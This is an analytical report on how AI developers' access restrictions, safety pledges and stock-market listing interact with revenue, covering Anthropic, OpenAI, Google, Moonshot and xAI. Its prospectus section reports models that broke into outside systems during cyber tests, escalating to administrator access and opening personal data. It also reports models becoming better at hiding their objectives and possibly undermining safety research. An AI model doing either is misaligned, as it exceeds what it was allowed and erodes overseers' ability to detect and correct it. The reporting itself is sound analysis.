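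Both companies' choices reflected business interests as well as safety. OpenAI was trying to win business customers from Anthropic, so it benefited from admitting many of them, while Anthropic was short of computing capacity and benefited from admitting few. The models also differed. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous for wide release, and if it was right, admitting fewer customers made sense.

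### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Carbon

On 28 October Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) called the company's strongest model, with leading cybersecurity skills. At first, only a small group of cyber defenders could use it (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). On 10 November Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

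Google had already explained why it stages releases. In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program, which aims to give defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers gain the same capabilities. More than 650 partners had joined, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure and widely used technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants, who apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google directs organisations that are not yet customers to its sign-up guide. Tying access to a cloud account lets Google monitor what happens there, but it also brings in cloud customers.

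Few organisations could have fixed much with a thirteen-day head start on Carbon's general release, because Anthropic found that confirming, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. The delay may have been more useful for testing Google's safeguards on friendly users. It is also hard to see the delay as a way to charge more, because Google gave up nearly two weeks of sales. Google did get publicity, since Carbon took first place in a widely followed ranking while almost nobody could use it.

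Google now includes Carbon in its $99.99 consumer plan and a different model, Gemini 4 Neon, in the $19.99 plan. This is the ordinary practice of selling different versions of a product at different prices, and Google can't tell from a subscription fee whether a customer is dangerous.

### The condition that kept banks away

Unlike a price gate, Anthropic's data-retention rule for Fable was hardest on the customers with the most money. Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on zero data retention, which means the AI supplier deletes their prompts and the model's answers immediately. From 9 June, anyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep both for 30 days. The rule overrode existing agreements, as Forrester warned its clients, and customers could not opt out. Individual subscribers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

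Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a plausible reason for keeping customers' requests. Some attacks become visible only when monitors compare many requests, so a developer that checked each request separately and then deleted it would miss them. Anthropic charged nothing for the retention requirement and gained no right to train models on business customers' data. In the example, the developer risks its $95,000 profit from the bank to catch attacks by others, which is strong evidence of a safety motive.

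On 1 September Anthropic changed this condition by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software still scans the data, but alerts go to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks, and does not charge for it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the change as backing away after customers objected. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so competition probably led Anthropic to act sooner.

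If the new system works, it preserves most of the protection without losing the banks as customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention until the system is ready, although checks on individual requests continue. Exempting these customers can be consistent with a safety gate, because they are mostly known companies with little reason to attack anyone. But Anthropic's own announcement mentions criminals who steal business customers' login details and who are hard to detect without monitoring over time, so Anthropic accepted more risk in the months before the system is ready to keep valuable customers.

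### Grok's images behind a paywall

xAI's restriction fails both parts of the test. In early January, users of its Grok chatbot on the social network X were turning photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. X argued that this would help to hold abusers accountable, presumably because a subscriber leaves payment details. The British government objected that it had merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

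A payment record may discourage some people, but a few dollars a month won't stop anyone determined to cause harm. The paywall also excluded millions of harmless users who had never paid. Anthropic's programme, by comparison, asks individuals for photo identification and a description of their work. The paywall might have been defensible as an emergency measure for a few days, since it quickly cut the number of users. Within a week, X stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. This was a safety restriction in the ordinary sense, because users could not pay to remove it.

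### Moonshot removes the skill instead

A developer can restrict who uses a model only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, so it cannot choose its users afterwards. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying Reuters, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the model's training text and the simulated tasks used to train it.

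In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version whose hacking skills had not been cut. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot therefore gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. It said it wanted only to avoid publishing weights that were more capable in cybersecurity than any model already available. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thought the account unusually frank for a product launch but noted that outsiders could not check the figures until Moonshot released the weights.

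Removing a capability treats everyone alike. No bank can pay for it and no favoured partner gets it early, so there is little room for a hidden commercial motive. But defenders lose the capability too. In the example, removal would prevent the anonymous buyer's $200,000 of harm but forfeit the $120,000 that society gains from the bank and the volunteers. Gating is better than removal if the developer can tell its applicants apart, but not otherwise.

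Moonshot may have had reasons besides safety for limiting its new Kimi model's hacking ability. China had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malicious software a week earlier, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the decision as coming amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks. Moonshot does charge some users differently, but it does so openly and by business size, not through a rule presented as a safety measure. Under the licence for the earlier Kimi K3, described by TechInformed, large businesses that sell access to the model must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, while companies using it internally do not need one.

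### Does unequal access favour large firms?

Critics of restricted access complain that declaring a model too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It called restricted access "the best of both worlds" for developers considering a stock-market listing, because they could make money from frightening capabilities while keeping them away from criminals.

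The publicity was real, but it doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger. Glasswing's members found thousands of serious flaws, and an advertising campaign would not need photo identification, rules against resale or a review by the US government. Anthropic also kept its strongest model off general sale for two months, even though customers were plainly willing to pay for it. Lasting restrictions on a product that rivals could match would be more suspicious.

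The other complaint is that developers gain power by choosing who gets access. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now help to decide which security companies can use the best tools. Two of the largest, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had Mythos Preview from the first day, while smaller competitors had to wait. Firms treat admission as a selling point. For example, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported one security vendor's acceptance as business news. When customers compete, selling to some and refusing others can do more damage than charging them different prices, because the excluded firm cannot get the product at all.

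Five of Glasswing's eleven outside partners (Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) owned shares in Anthropic or bought some in November. That is a conflict of interest but only weak evidence of favouritism, because most of the five would be on any sensible list of companies whose software the world depends on.

Selecting by size may exclude the organisations that would benefit most from access. A large bank already employs hundreds of security specialists, whereas a small hospital may have none. Anthropic's best answer is that many of the organisations it chose write software that others use. If Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, the hospital benefits without using Mythos itself, provided that it installs the update. This argument is strong for shared software but doesn't apply to systems that only the hospital uses.

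OpenAI wants to replace judgement with objective identity checks, so that its staff do not decide who deserves access. That works for individuals at the lower levels, but businesses still apply through a company representative, who has sales to think about. Anthropic says access should keep widening. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need such tools, and its October programme was a large step in that direction. In April it had also suggested that an independent body might be best placed to do this kind of work. Such a body would have no revenue to protect, which would remove most of the suspicion that access is restricted for profit, but for now Anthropic decides who joins its two lower levels and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

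Restricting access to a model can protect against misuse and support higher prices, but only for a limited time. In June, Anthropic expected that many other developers would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Once an equally capable model is free to download, restricting access no longer keeps those capabilities from attackers, and the developer can no longer charge extra for access.

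## What have developers done when safety restrictions cost them revenue?

AI developers have sometimes kept a safety restriction that lost them money, and sometimes dropped one before it could reduce their revenue. Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers in 2025 and refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and it has stood by both decisions. In the week it refused the Pentagon, it also withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Eleven days after listing, it delayed training its next model, and its shares rose. Its rivals' records are just as mixed, with no clear split between listed and private companies.

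| Date | Time from listing | Anthropic's decision | Estimated cost | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 14 months before | Stops serving Chinese-owned companies | Several hundred million dollars | Yes |
| February 2026 | 9 months before | Withdraws its promise to pause training | None (removes a possible cost) | The promise has not returned |
| February 2026 | 9 months before | Refuses the Pentagon's terms | A $200m contract, with billions more at risk | Yes |
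| April 2026 | 7 months before | Keeps Mythos Preview off general sale | Unknown | For two months, until a version with more safeguards |
| June 2026 | 5 months before | Stores Fable 5 users' data for 30 days | Business from banks and others | Relaxed from September |
| November 2026 | 11 days after | Delays training by at least six weeks | Probably less than $4.1bn | Runs until at least January |
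| November 2026 | 11 days after | Pauses general release of new frontier models | Unknown, and grows with time | No end date |
| November 2026 | 11 days after | Waits 14 days before using new models for research | Unknown | An experiment |

### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy it through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped this by refusing to sell to any company more than half owned by owners in a country where it does not sell. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. If that meant $300 million a year, it was about 5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. The same amount would be less than half a percent now, though sales to those customers would presumably have grown too.

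Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force the companies it excluded to help China's military and intelligence services. But some of those companies develop competing models and could have trained them on Claude's answers, so a developer with no interest in safety might have made the same decision.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had listed nine actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's concern for safety. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including refusing to sell to Chinese companies, strictly filtering biology questions and delaying Mythos. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

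### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and talks collapsed in late February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, describes the consequences. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before publicly applied to an American company. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk.

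Anthropic's accounts show little sign that the refusal caused losses on that scale. The contract was worth little more than 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year, and total revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the dispute. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute.

In March a federal judge blocked the designation, finding that it was probably retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dispute was therefore unsettled, and Anthropic's restriction still in place, when the company went public. Anthropic warned in its filing that similar government action could damage its reputation and deter customers, according to The News International's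 *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026).

Some private investors objected to how Amodei dealt with the government. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article by The Information, reports complaints that Amodei would not listen even to prominent technology figures about threats as serious as the Pentagon dispute. One investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The complaints may have been about tactics rather than the restriction itself. Still, they show that Anthropic's investors could be unhappy about an expensive dispute without getting it settled.

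*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the refusal was also good for business, because customers want AI they can trust. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. But its annualised revenue had grown about fivefold since the end of 2025, which is more than enough to explain the rise even if the refusal did not contribute to it.

### Withdrawing the promise to pause

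Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. In the original text, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became too capable for the safeguards. That version also let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the numerical thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy with more general descriptions. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but non-binding.

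Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense for the company to make binding commitments alone while competitors were racing ahead. The company's reasoning was that if only the most careful developer stops, the least careful ones take the lead. The research institute GovAI largely agreed, noting that Anthropic had not weakened its existing protections. It preferred an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep, but warned that other companies had copied Anthropic's policy and might now back away from their own commitments too.

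*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also blames investors' expectations, noting that each weakening of the policy came at a higher valuation. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's valuation had risen so steadily that almost anything it did later happened at a higher one, including its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The essay's better argument is that a valuation requiring hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue by 2030 leaves little room for an indefinite pause. Private investors can expect that revenue as firmly as public ones.

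The two February decisions also put different amounts of revenue at risk. Refusing one customer's terms risked a large but limited amount of business, whereas a pause in training would have had no fixed end and would have let rivals get ahead in competing for every customer. The refusal could also earn Anthropic some goodwill because it was public, while few customers would have noticed a training run that never started. Investors paid more for the company despite SaferAI's lower scores, though they may have known about the scores and cared more about revenue.

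Calvin's list included the new policy and a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. By June, the chance that Anthropic would ever pause had fallen from roughly a third to about 2% on a prediction market. Five months later Anthropic did delay a training run, but the delay was voluntary and Anthropic could have cancelled it.

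### Three steps after the listing

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced three restrictions at Anthropic. The company delayed the main training run (pretraining) of its next model from November until at least January, while smaller-scale research continued. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

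Anthropic planned to use the delay to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to act on its users' intentions and on human values. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The delay could last longer if progress by January was poor. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press).

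Amodei had explained the reasons for the slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. The essay also accepted that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

Amodei's remedy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. When a recruit joins because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few conversations, Amodei says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This works best for a company at the front of the field, so Anthropic has a reason to stay there, but doing so also makes the whole field move faster. Amodei admits that tension but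 says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Pressure from critics and staff is another plausible motive. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement, now with more than 1,000 signatories, about Anthropic's risk-taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading, and several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. A developer that depends on a few thousand skilled people has a commercial reason to answer such criticism.

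### Why the shares' rise is hard to interpret

Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher on 30 November and were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading, according to Reuters figures relayed by Parekh. That implies a previous close of about $91.50. The early gain added about $130 billion to Anthropic's fully diluted valuation.

That gain can't be credited to the delay. The shares had already climbed 24% from their 25 November low before Amodei published the essay, and they rose another 22% from that early price to the close on 3 December. The market was recovering from a slump, and Anthropic's shares are thinly traded, so their price moves easily.

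Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. On 1 December the company said it had found a way to undo one type of encryption, but with no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. Investors who believed the rumours might have bought the shares because they thought Anthropic's models were stronger than they had realised.

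Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the market's movement from the share's movement, then averaging over many similar announcements so that unrelated news cancels out. With only one announcement, they can't average out unrelated moves, which can be large. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, though the company hadn't delayed anything. If ordinary daily moves have a standard deviation of 8% and the true effect of a safety delay is 2%, it would take about 64 such announcements for the effect to be twice the standard error (8% ÷ √64 = 1%).

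Even a reliable estimate would combine several reactions. Investors may have thought the delay would prevent an expensive accident, or that it meant the model was powerful. They may also have expected the law Amodei proposed in the same essay to slow rivals as well. The price move does show that any dislike of the delay did not outweigh the other news that morning. Managers who feared a collapse will probably be less afraid next time, which matters more for future decisions than the exact percentage.

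Extending the delay in January would be a harder test for Anthropic if its shares were falling and a competitor had just released a better model.

### What would six weeks cost?

Because models less than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, a late one could be expensive. The preliminary figures put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45%, and another quarter of 45% growth would bring in $24.4 billion. For a high estimate of the cost, assume that new models cause all of this growth and that the delay pushes every later sale back by six weeks, or about half a quarter. If g is the quarterly growth rate and d is the delay in quarters, then:

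revenue lost = $16.8bn × (1 + g) × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g)^d]

With g = 0.45 and d = 0.5, the loss is about $4.1 billion. The table changes the assumptions.

| Case | Quarterly growth | Delay in sales | Revenue lost in one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate | 45% | Six weeks | $4.1bn |
| Slower growth | 20% | Six weeks | $1.8bn |
| Anthropic makes up four weeks | 45% | Two weeks | $1.5bn |
| Slower growth and four weeks made up | 20% | Two weeks | $0.6bn |
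| No growth for a full quarter | 45% | Thirteen weeks | $7.6bn |

The high estimate is probably too high. It counts all of a customer's spending on Opus 5.5 as revenue from a new model, even if the customer switched from Opus 5 and would have kept paying for it. Anthropic also delayed the start of a process that takes months, so it may make up some of the time before release. Growth will probably be slower by then. Anthropic is short of computing power, so it also benefits from being able to serve customers with the chips that would have been training the new model.

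An earlier interruption also suggests a lower figure. When the export controls of 12 June barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models worldwide. According to Parekh (2026), *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the interruption lasted twenty days. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the quarter that included most of the interruption, and grew by about 45% in the next. The comparison is imperfect, because Fable had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended and few customers depended on it.

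The cost could also exceed $4.1 billion. The formula covers one quarter, but if Anthropic never made up the six weeks, its revenue would be lower in every later quarter while it was still growing. For an investor who wants 12% a year, receiving all future profits six weeks late reduces their value by about 1.3%, or $19 billion at the offer price. Customers who moved to a rival and stayed there would add to the loss. Still, $19 billion is small compared with the $130 billion rise on the morning of the announcement, which is another reason to think that investors were reacting to more than the delay.

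The pause in general releases may cost more than the training delay, because it has no end date and affects models that are closer to sale. The last row of the table shows roughly how much Anthropic would lose if the pause stopped growth for a whole quarter. But Anthropic had released version 5.2 of its top models only weeks earlier, so the pause began when its products were new and a delay would lose the least revenue.

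### Did the steps slow anything?

Safety researchers doubt that Anthropic's six-week training delay will do much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the eventual training run should start from better methods.

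If Anthropic's commercial progress also slipped by only two or three days, the revenue formula would give a loss of about $250 million instead of $4.1 billion. The commercial delay could be longer than the research delay, because a company can release a product six weeks late while its research stays on schedule. But the critics' argument gives some reason to think that a delay that hardly slows capabilities may also cost little revenue, which would make it weaker evidence that a company is willing to sacrifice revenue.

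The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply to every new frontier model. Developers increasingly use each model to help build the next, so each wait would slow that cycle. The AI Futures Project expects that if Anthropic kept up the practice, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

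In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Amodei's offer of a two-week slowdown hardly worth commenting on. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. The comparison assumes that only stopping is safe. Amodei rejects stopping because he argues it would let authoritarian states build the technology first. Readers who share that worry will judge a small slowdown less harshly, but they still have reason to ask for more than two weeks.

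Anthropic had told investors to expect very little restraint of this kind. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as promising no unilateral slowdown, apart from admitting outside evaluators. Mowshowitz also thinks it plays down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In the prospectus, Anthropic presents using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan and claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. As Kitson noted, the prospectus does warn that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors.

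Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic slowed down alone in the activity it had described as central to its business, which counts in its favour. But the slowdown is a voluntary 14-day experiment that Anthropic can end whenever it likes, so it is compatible with a prospectus that contains no promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways outsiders cannot see.

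### OpenAI, Google and SpaceX

During the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Altman said the contract reflected similar principles on surveillance and weapons, but critics thought its wording was much looser. xAI had already accepted military use for any lawful purpose. All three companies were private at the time, so a stock-market listing can't explain their different choices. Possible explanations include their leaders' beliefs and how badly each company wanted the work.

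OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, in April 2025 so that it could lower some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was a private company at the time, and it made the change ten months before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, for much the same competitive reason.

In September 2026, Altman gave safety as a reason not to list OpenAI. That same month, the company released GPT-6 Astra. *AISN #81* reported concerns that the model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Although OpenAI was private, it still had a financial reason not to delay Astra, which was helping it win back business customers from Anthropic.

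While listed, Google has adopted and later abandoned a restriction that could reduce its revenue. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on analysing drone footage, it pledged not to develop AI for weapons and said it would let the drone contract lapse. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the required certifications and might well have lost the bid. Winning would have added less than 1% to its annual revenue.

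Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI. It was publicly listed throughout, so the listing itself cannot explain why it gave up revenue in 2018 and reversed that decision seven years later. Staff protests were strong in 2018, and the military market for AI was much larger by 2025. In October 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Carbon from the public for 13 days after giving it to cyber defenders. A company may get little credit for such a short delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, treated the wait as bad marketing rather than caution.

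Less is documented about SpaceX's restrictions since it listed in June. The best-documented one, a block on sexualised edits of real people's photographs, dates from January, when xAI was still a separate private company, and followed a public outcry. Refusing military terms, as Anthropic did, would be particularly expensive for SpaceX. According to The News International, SpaceX described good relations with US government agencies in its IPO filing as crucial to its businesses, which include launching the government's rockets and satellites.

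Altman, Musk and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Endorsing a slowdown for everyone puts a company at very little disadvantage, because its competitors would have to slow down too. Slowing down alone is harder, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the intense pressure on each company not to do it. Anthropic's training delay is a small exception, made by a newly listed company whose founders cannot be outvoted.

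## Can disclosure, liability and investors make a listed developer more careful?

A listing can also push a developer towards caution. To sell shares, Anthropic had to describe its own dangers in a document, and it can be sued if that document is false. Its shareholders can now include pension funds that own shares in nearly every listed company and would lose money if an AI accident damaged the other companies. These pressures do more to protect investors from unpleasant surprises than to protect the public from harm. Rules that bind every developer would probably achieve more, because a careful company would lose less business to its rivals.

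### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October prospectus contains about 69,800 words of risk warnings (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Meta's had 15,600, but the filing of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum had 50,400, so length alone proves little. The content, however, is unusual. Anthropic acknowledges concerns, some from its own staff, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also admits that its best models could already give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, that its safeguards are incomplete, and that people have got around them before (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

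Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to escape oversight.

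A less dramatic but possibly more important warning is that Anthropic could become worse at detecting misaligned models. Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", according to a passage quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

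Anthropic warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also warns that such measures could slow it down against less constrained rivals. Anthropic has therefore told investors in writing that it may prove either too careless or too careful.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger. He points out that it mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice ("concerns have been raised"). Anthropic thus reports that people are worried without saying how worried the company itself is. Amodei has been much blunter elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

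Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in an IPO filing. If Mills is right, SpaceX did not go as far when it listed in June. A milder filing isn't evidence that a company's models are safer, because its leaders and lawyers decide how much to disclose voluntarily.

### Do warnings change anyone's behaviour?

Disclosure would make Anthropic safer only if investors learned something from it, paid less for the shares as a result, and the lower price gave managers a reason to reduce the danger. The warnings don't seem to have lowered the price. Investors had more than three weeks to read them and then paid $83 a share, above the range Anthropic first proposed. They may already have known most of what the warnings said, since Anthropic talks about these risks constantly.

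The share price is also a poor measure of the worst risk, human extinction, because people who avoid Anthropic's shares would fare no better than its shareholders if it happened. A rational investor who believed Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% could therefore ignore it when choosing between Anthropic and a company outside AI. Investors have more reason to care about accidents that would ruin one company without badly damaging the rest of the market.

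A company that warns investors about a danger doesn't have to do anything about it. The warning can even protect the company, because American courts often dismiss claims over an optimistic forecast if the company set out the specific risks beside it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list whatever might go wrong, and a reader can't tell from a long list which dangers seriously worry the managers.

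Securities law also requires a company to disclose only facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. That depends partly on the company's size, so a larger developer can do more harm before the harm becomes financially important to its owners. If one of Anthropic's models caused $100 million of damage to a hospital network, the damage would equal about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for a quarter. Anthropic might still have to report the accident because of what it implied about other models, but the cost alone would probably not require it.

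*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm people other than investors. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has worked with Oxfam to assemble a register of 103 AI risks from court cases, investigations and technical reports. Its examples include people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on software. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of skills. In the new statement, Anthropic would have to explain who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

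Some of the register's examples have nothing to do with Anthropic, so a useful statement would need to cover only Anthropic's own models. Someone would also need to enforce it. Anthropic already reports on its public benefit, and Chakravorti complains that those reports describe effort rather than results. A second unaudited report would have the same weakness. But if Anthropic had to file the statement with the SEC, false claims in it would carry some legal risk.

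### Suing over a false statement

American shareholders mainly use two laws to sue over misleading statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the documents a company files to register shares for sale, and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under a 1934 act, covers securities fraud more generally.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The prospectus and the rest of the registration statement | Anything the company tells investors, at any time |
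| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Anyone who bought or sold at a distorted price |
| Must they prove intent? | No, the company is liable even for an honest mistake | Yes, they must show intent or recklessness |
| Loss they can claim | The fall from the offer price, or from the price paid if lower | The part of their loss that the falsehood caused |

Suppose someone bought an Anthropic share at the close on 3 December for $121.04, and the price fell to $60 after a serious falsehood in the prospectus came to light. Under Section 11, the buyer could claim at most $23, the difference between the $83 offer price and $60. Under Rule 10b-5, the claim could reach $61, the buyer's full loss, but only if the buyer proved that Anthropic had lied or been reckless. If every share in the public offering qualified for the $23, Anthropic would owe about $26 billion, roughly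 a tenth of the cash it had after the November sales. It would owe less if it could show that part of the fall had another cause.

To sue under Section 11, buyers must be able to trace their shares to the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case about the software company Slack. Tracing is fairly easy while lock-up agreements keep most older shares off the market. Once insiders begin selling, people who buy on the exchange will struggle to show that their shares came from the offering. Section 11 is therefore strongest in a company's first months on the market.

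Liability for false statements can improve safety when a developer lists its shares, because directors are personally liable unless they can show that they investigated. A director who could be liable for a claim about safeguards has good reason to ask for the test results. But a company can also avoid this liability by disclosing that its safeguards are poor, and still sell the model.

### When is a safety promise specific enough?

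Courts dismiss legal claims over vague boasts because they reason that no sensible investor relies on such statements. The examples below show roughly which statements are too vague to support a claim. All are invented except the 14-day wait.

| Statement | Could shareholders sue if things went wrong? |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Very unlikely, because it is too vague to be false |
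| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Only if managers did not believe it, or hid facts that undermined it |
| "Users may get around our safeguards" | Possibly, if users had already done so and the company knew |
| "We will wait 14 days before using a new model for research" | Yes, if the company never meant to wait, but not merely because it later changed its mind |
| "No model has entered an outside system without permission" | Yes, if one had |

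The third example starts with a lawsuit against Facebook, which had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over the warning because it presented something that had already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from such cases. The company states that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and it describes the break-ins during testing as things that had happened. Here the threat of a lawsuit probably did make a developer's disclosure more informative.

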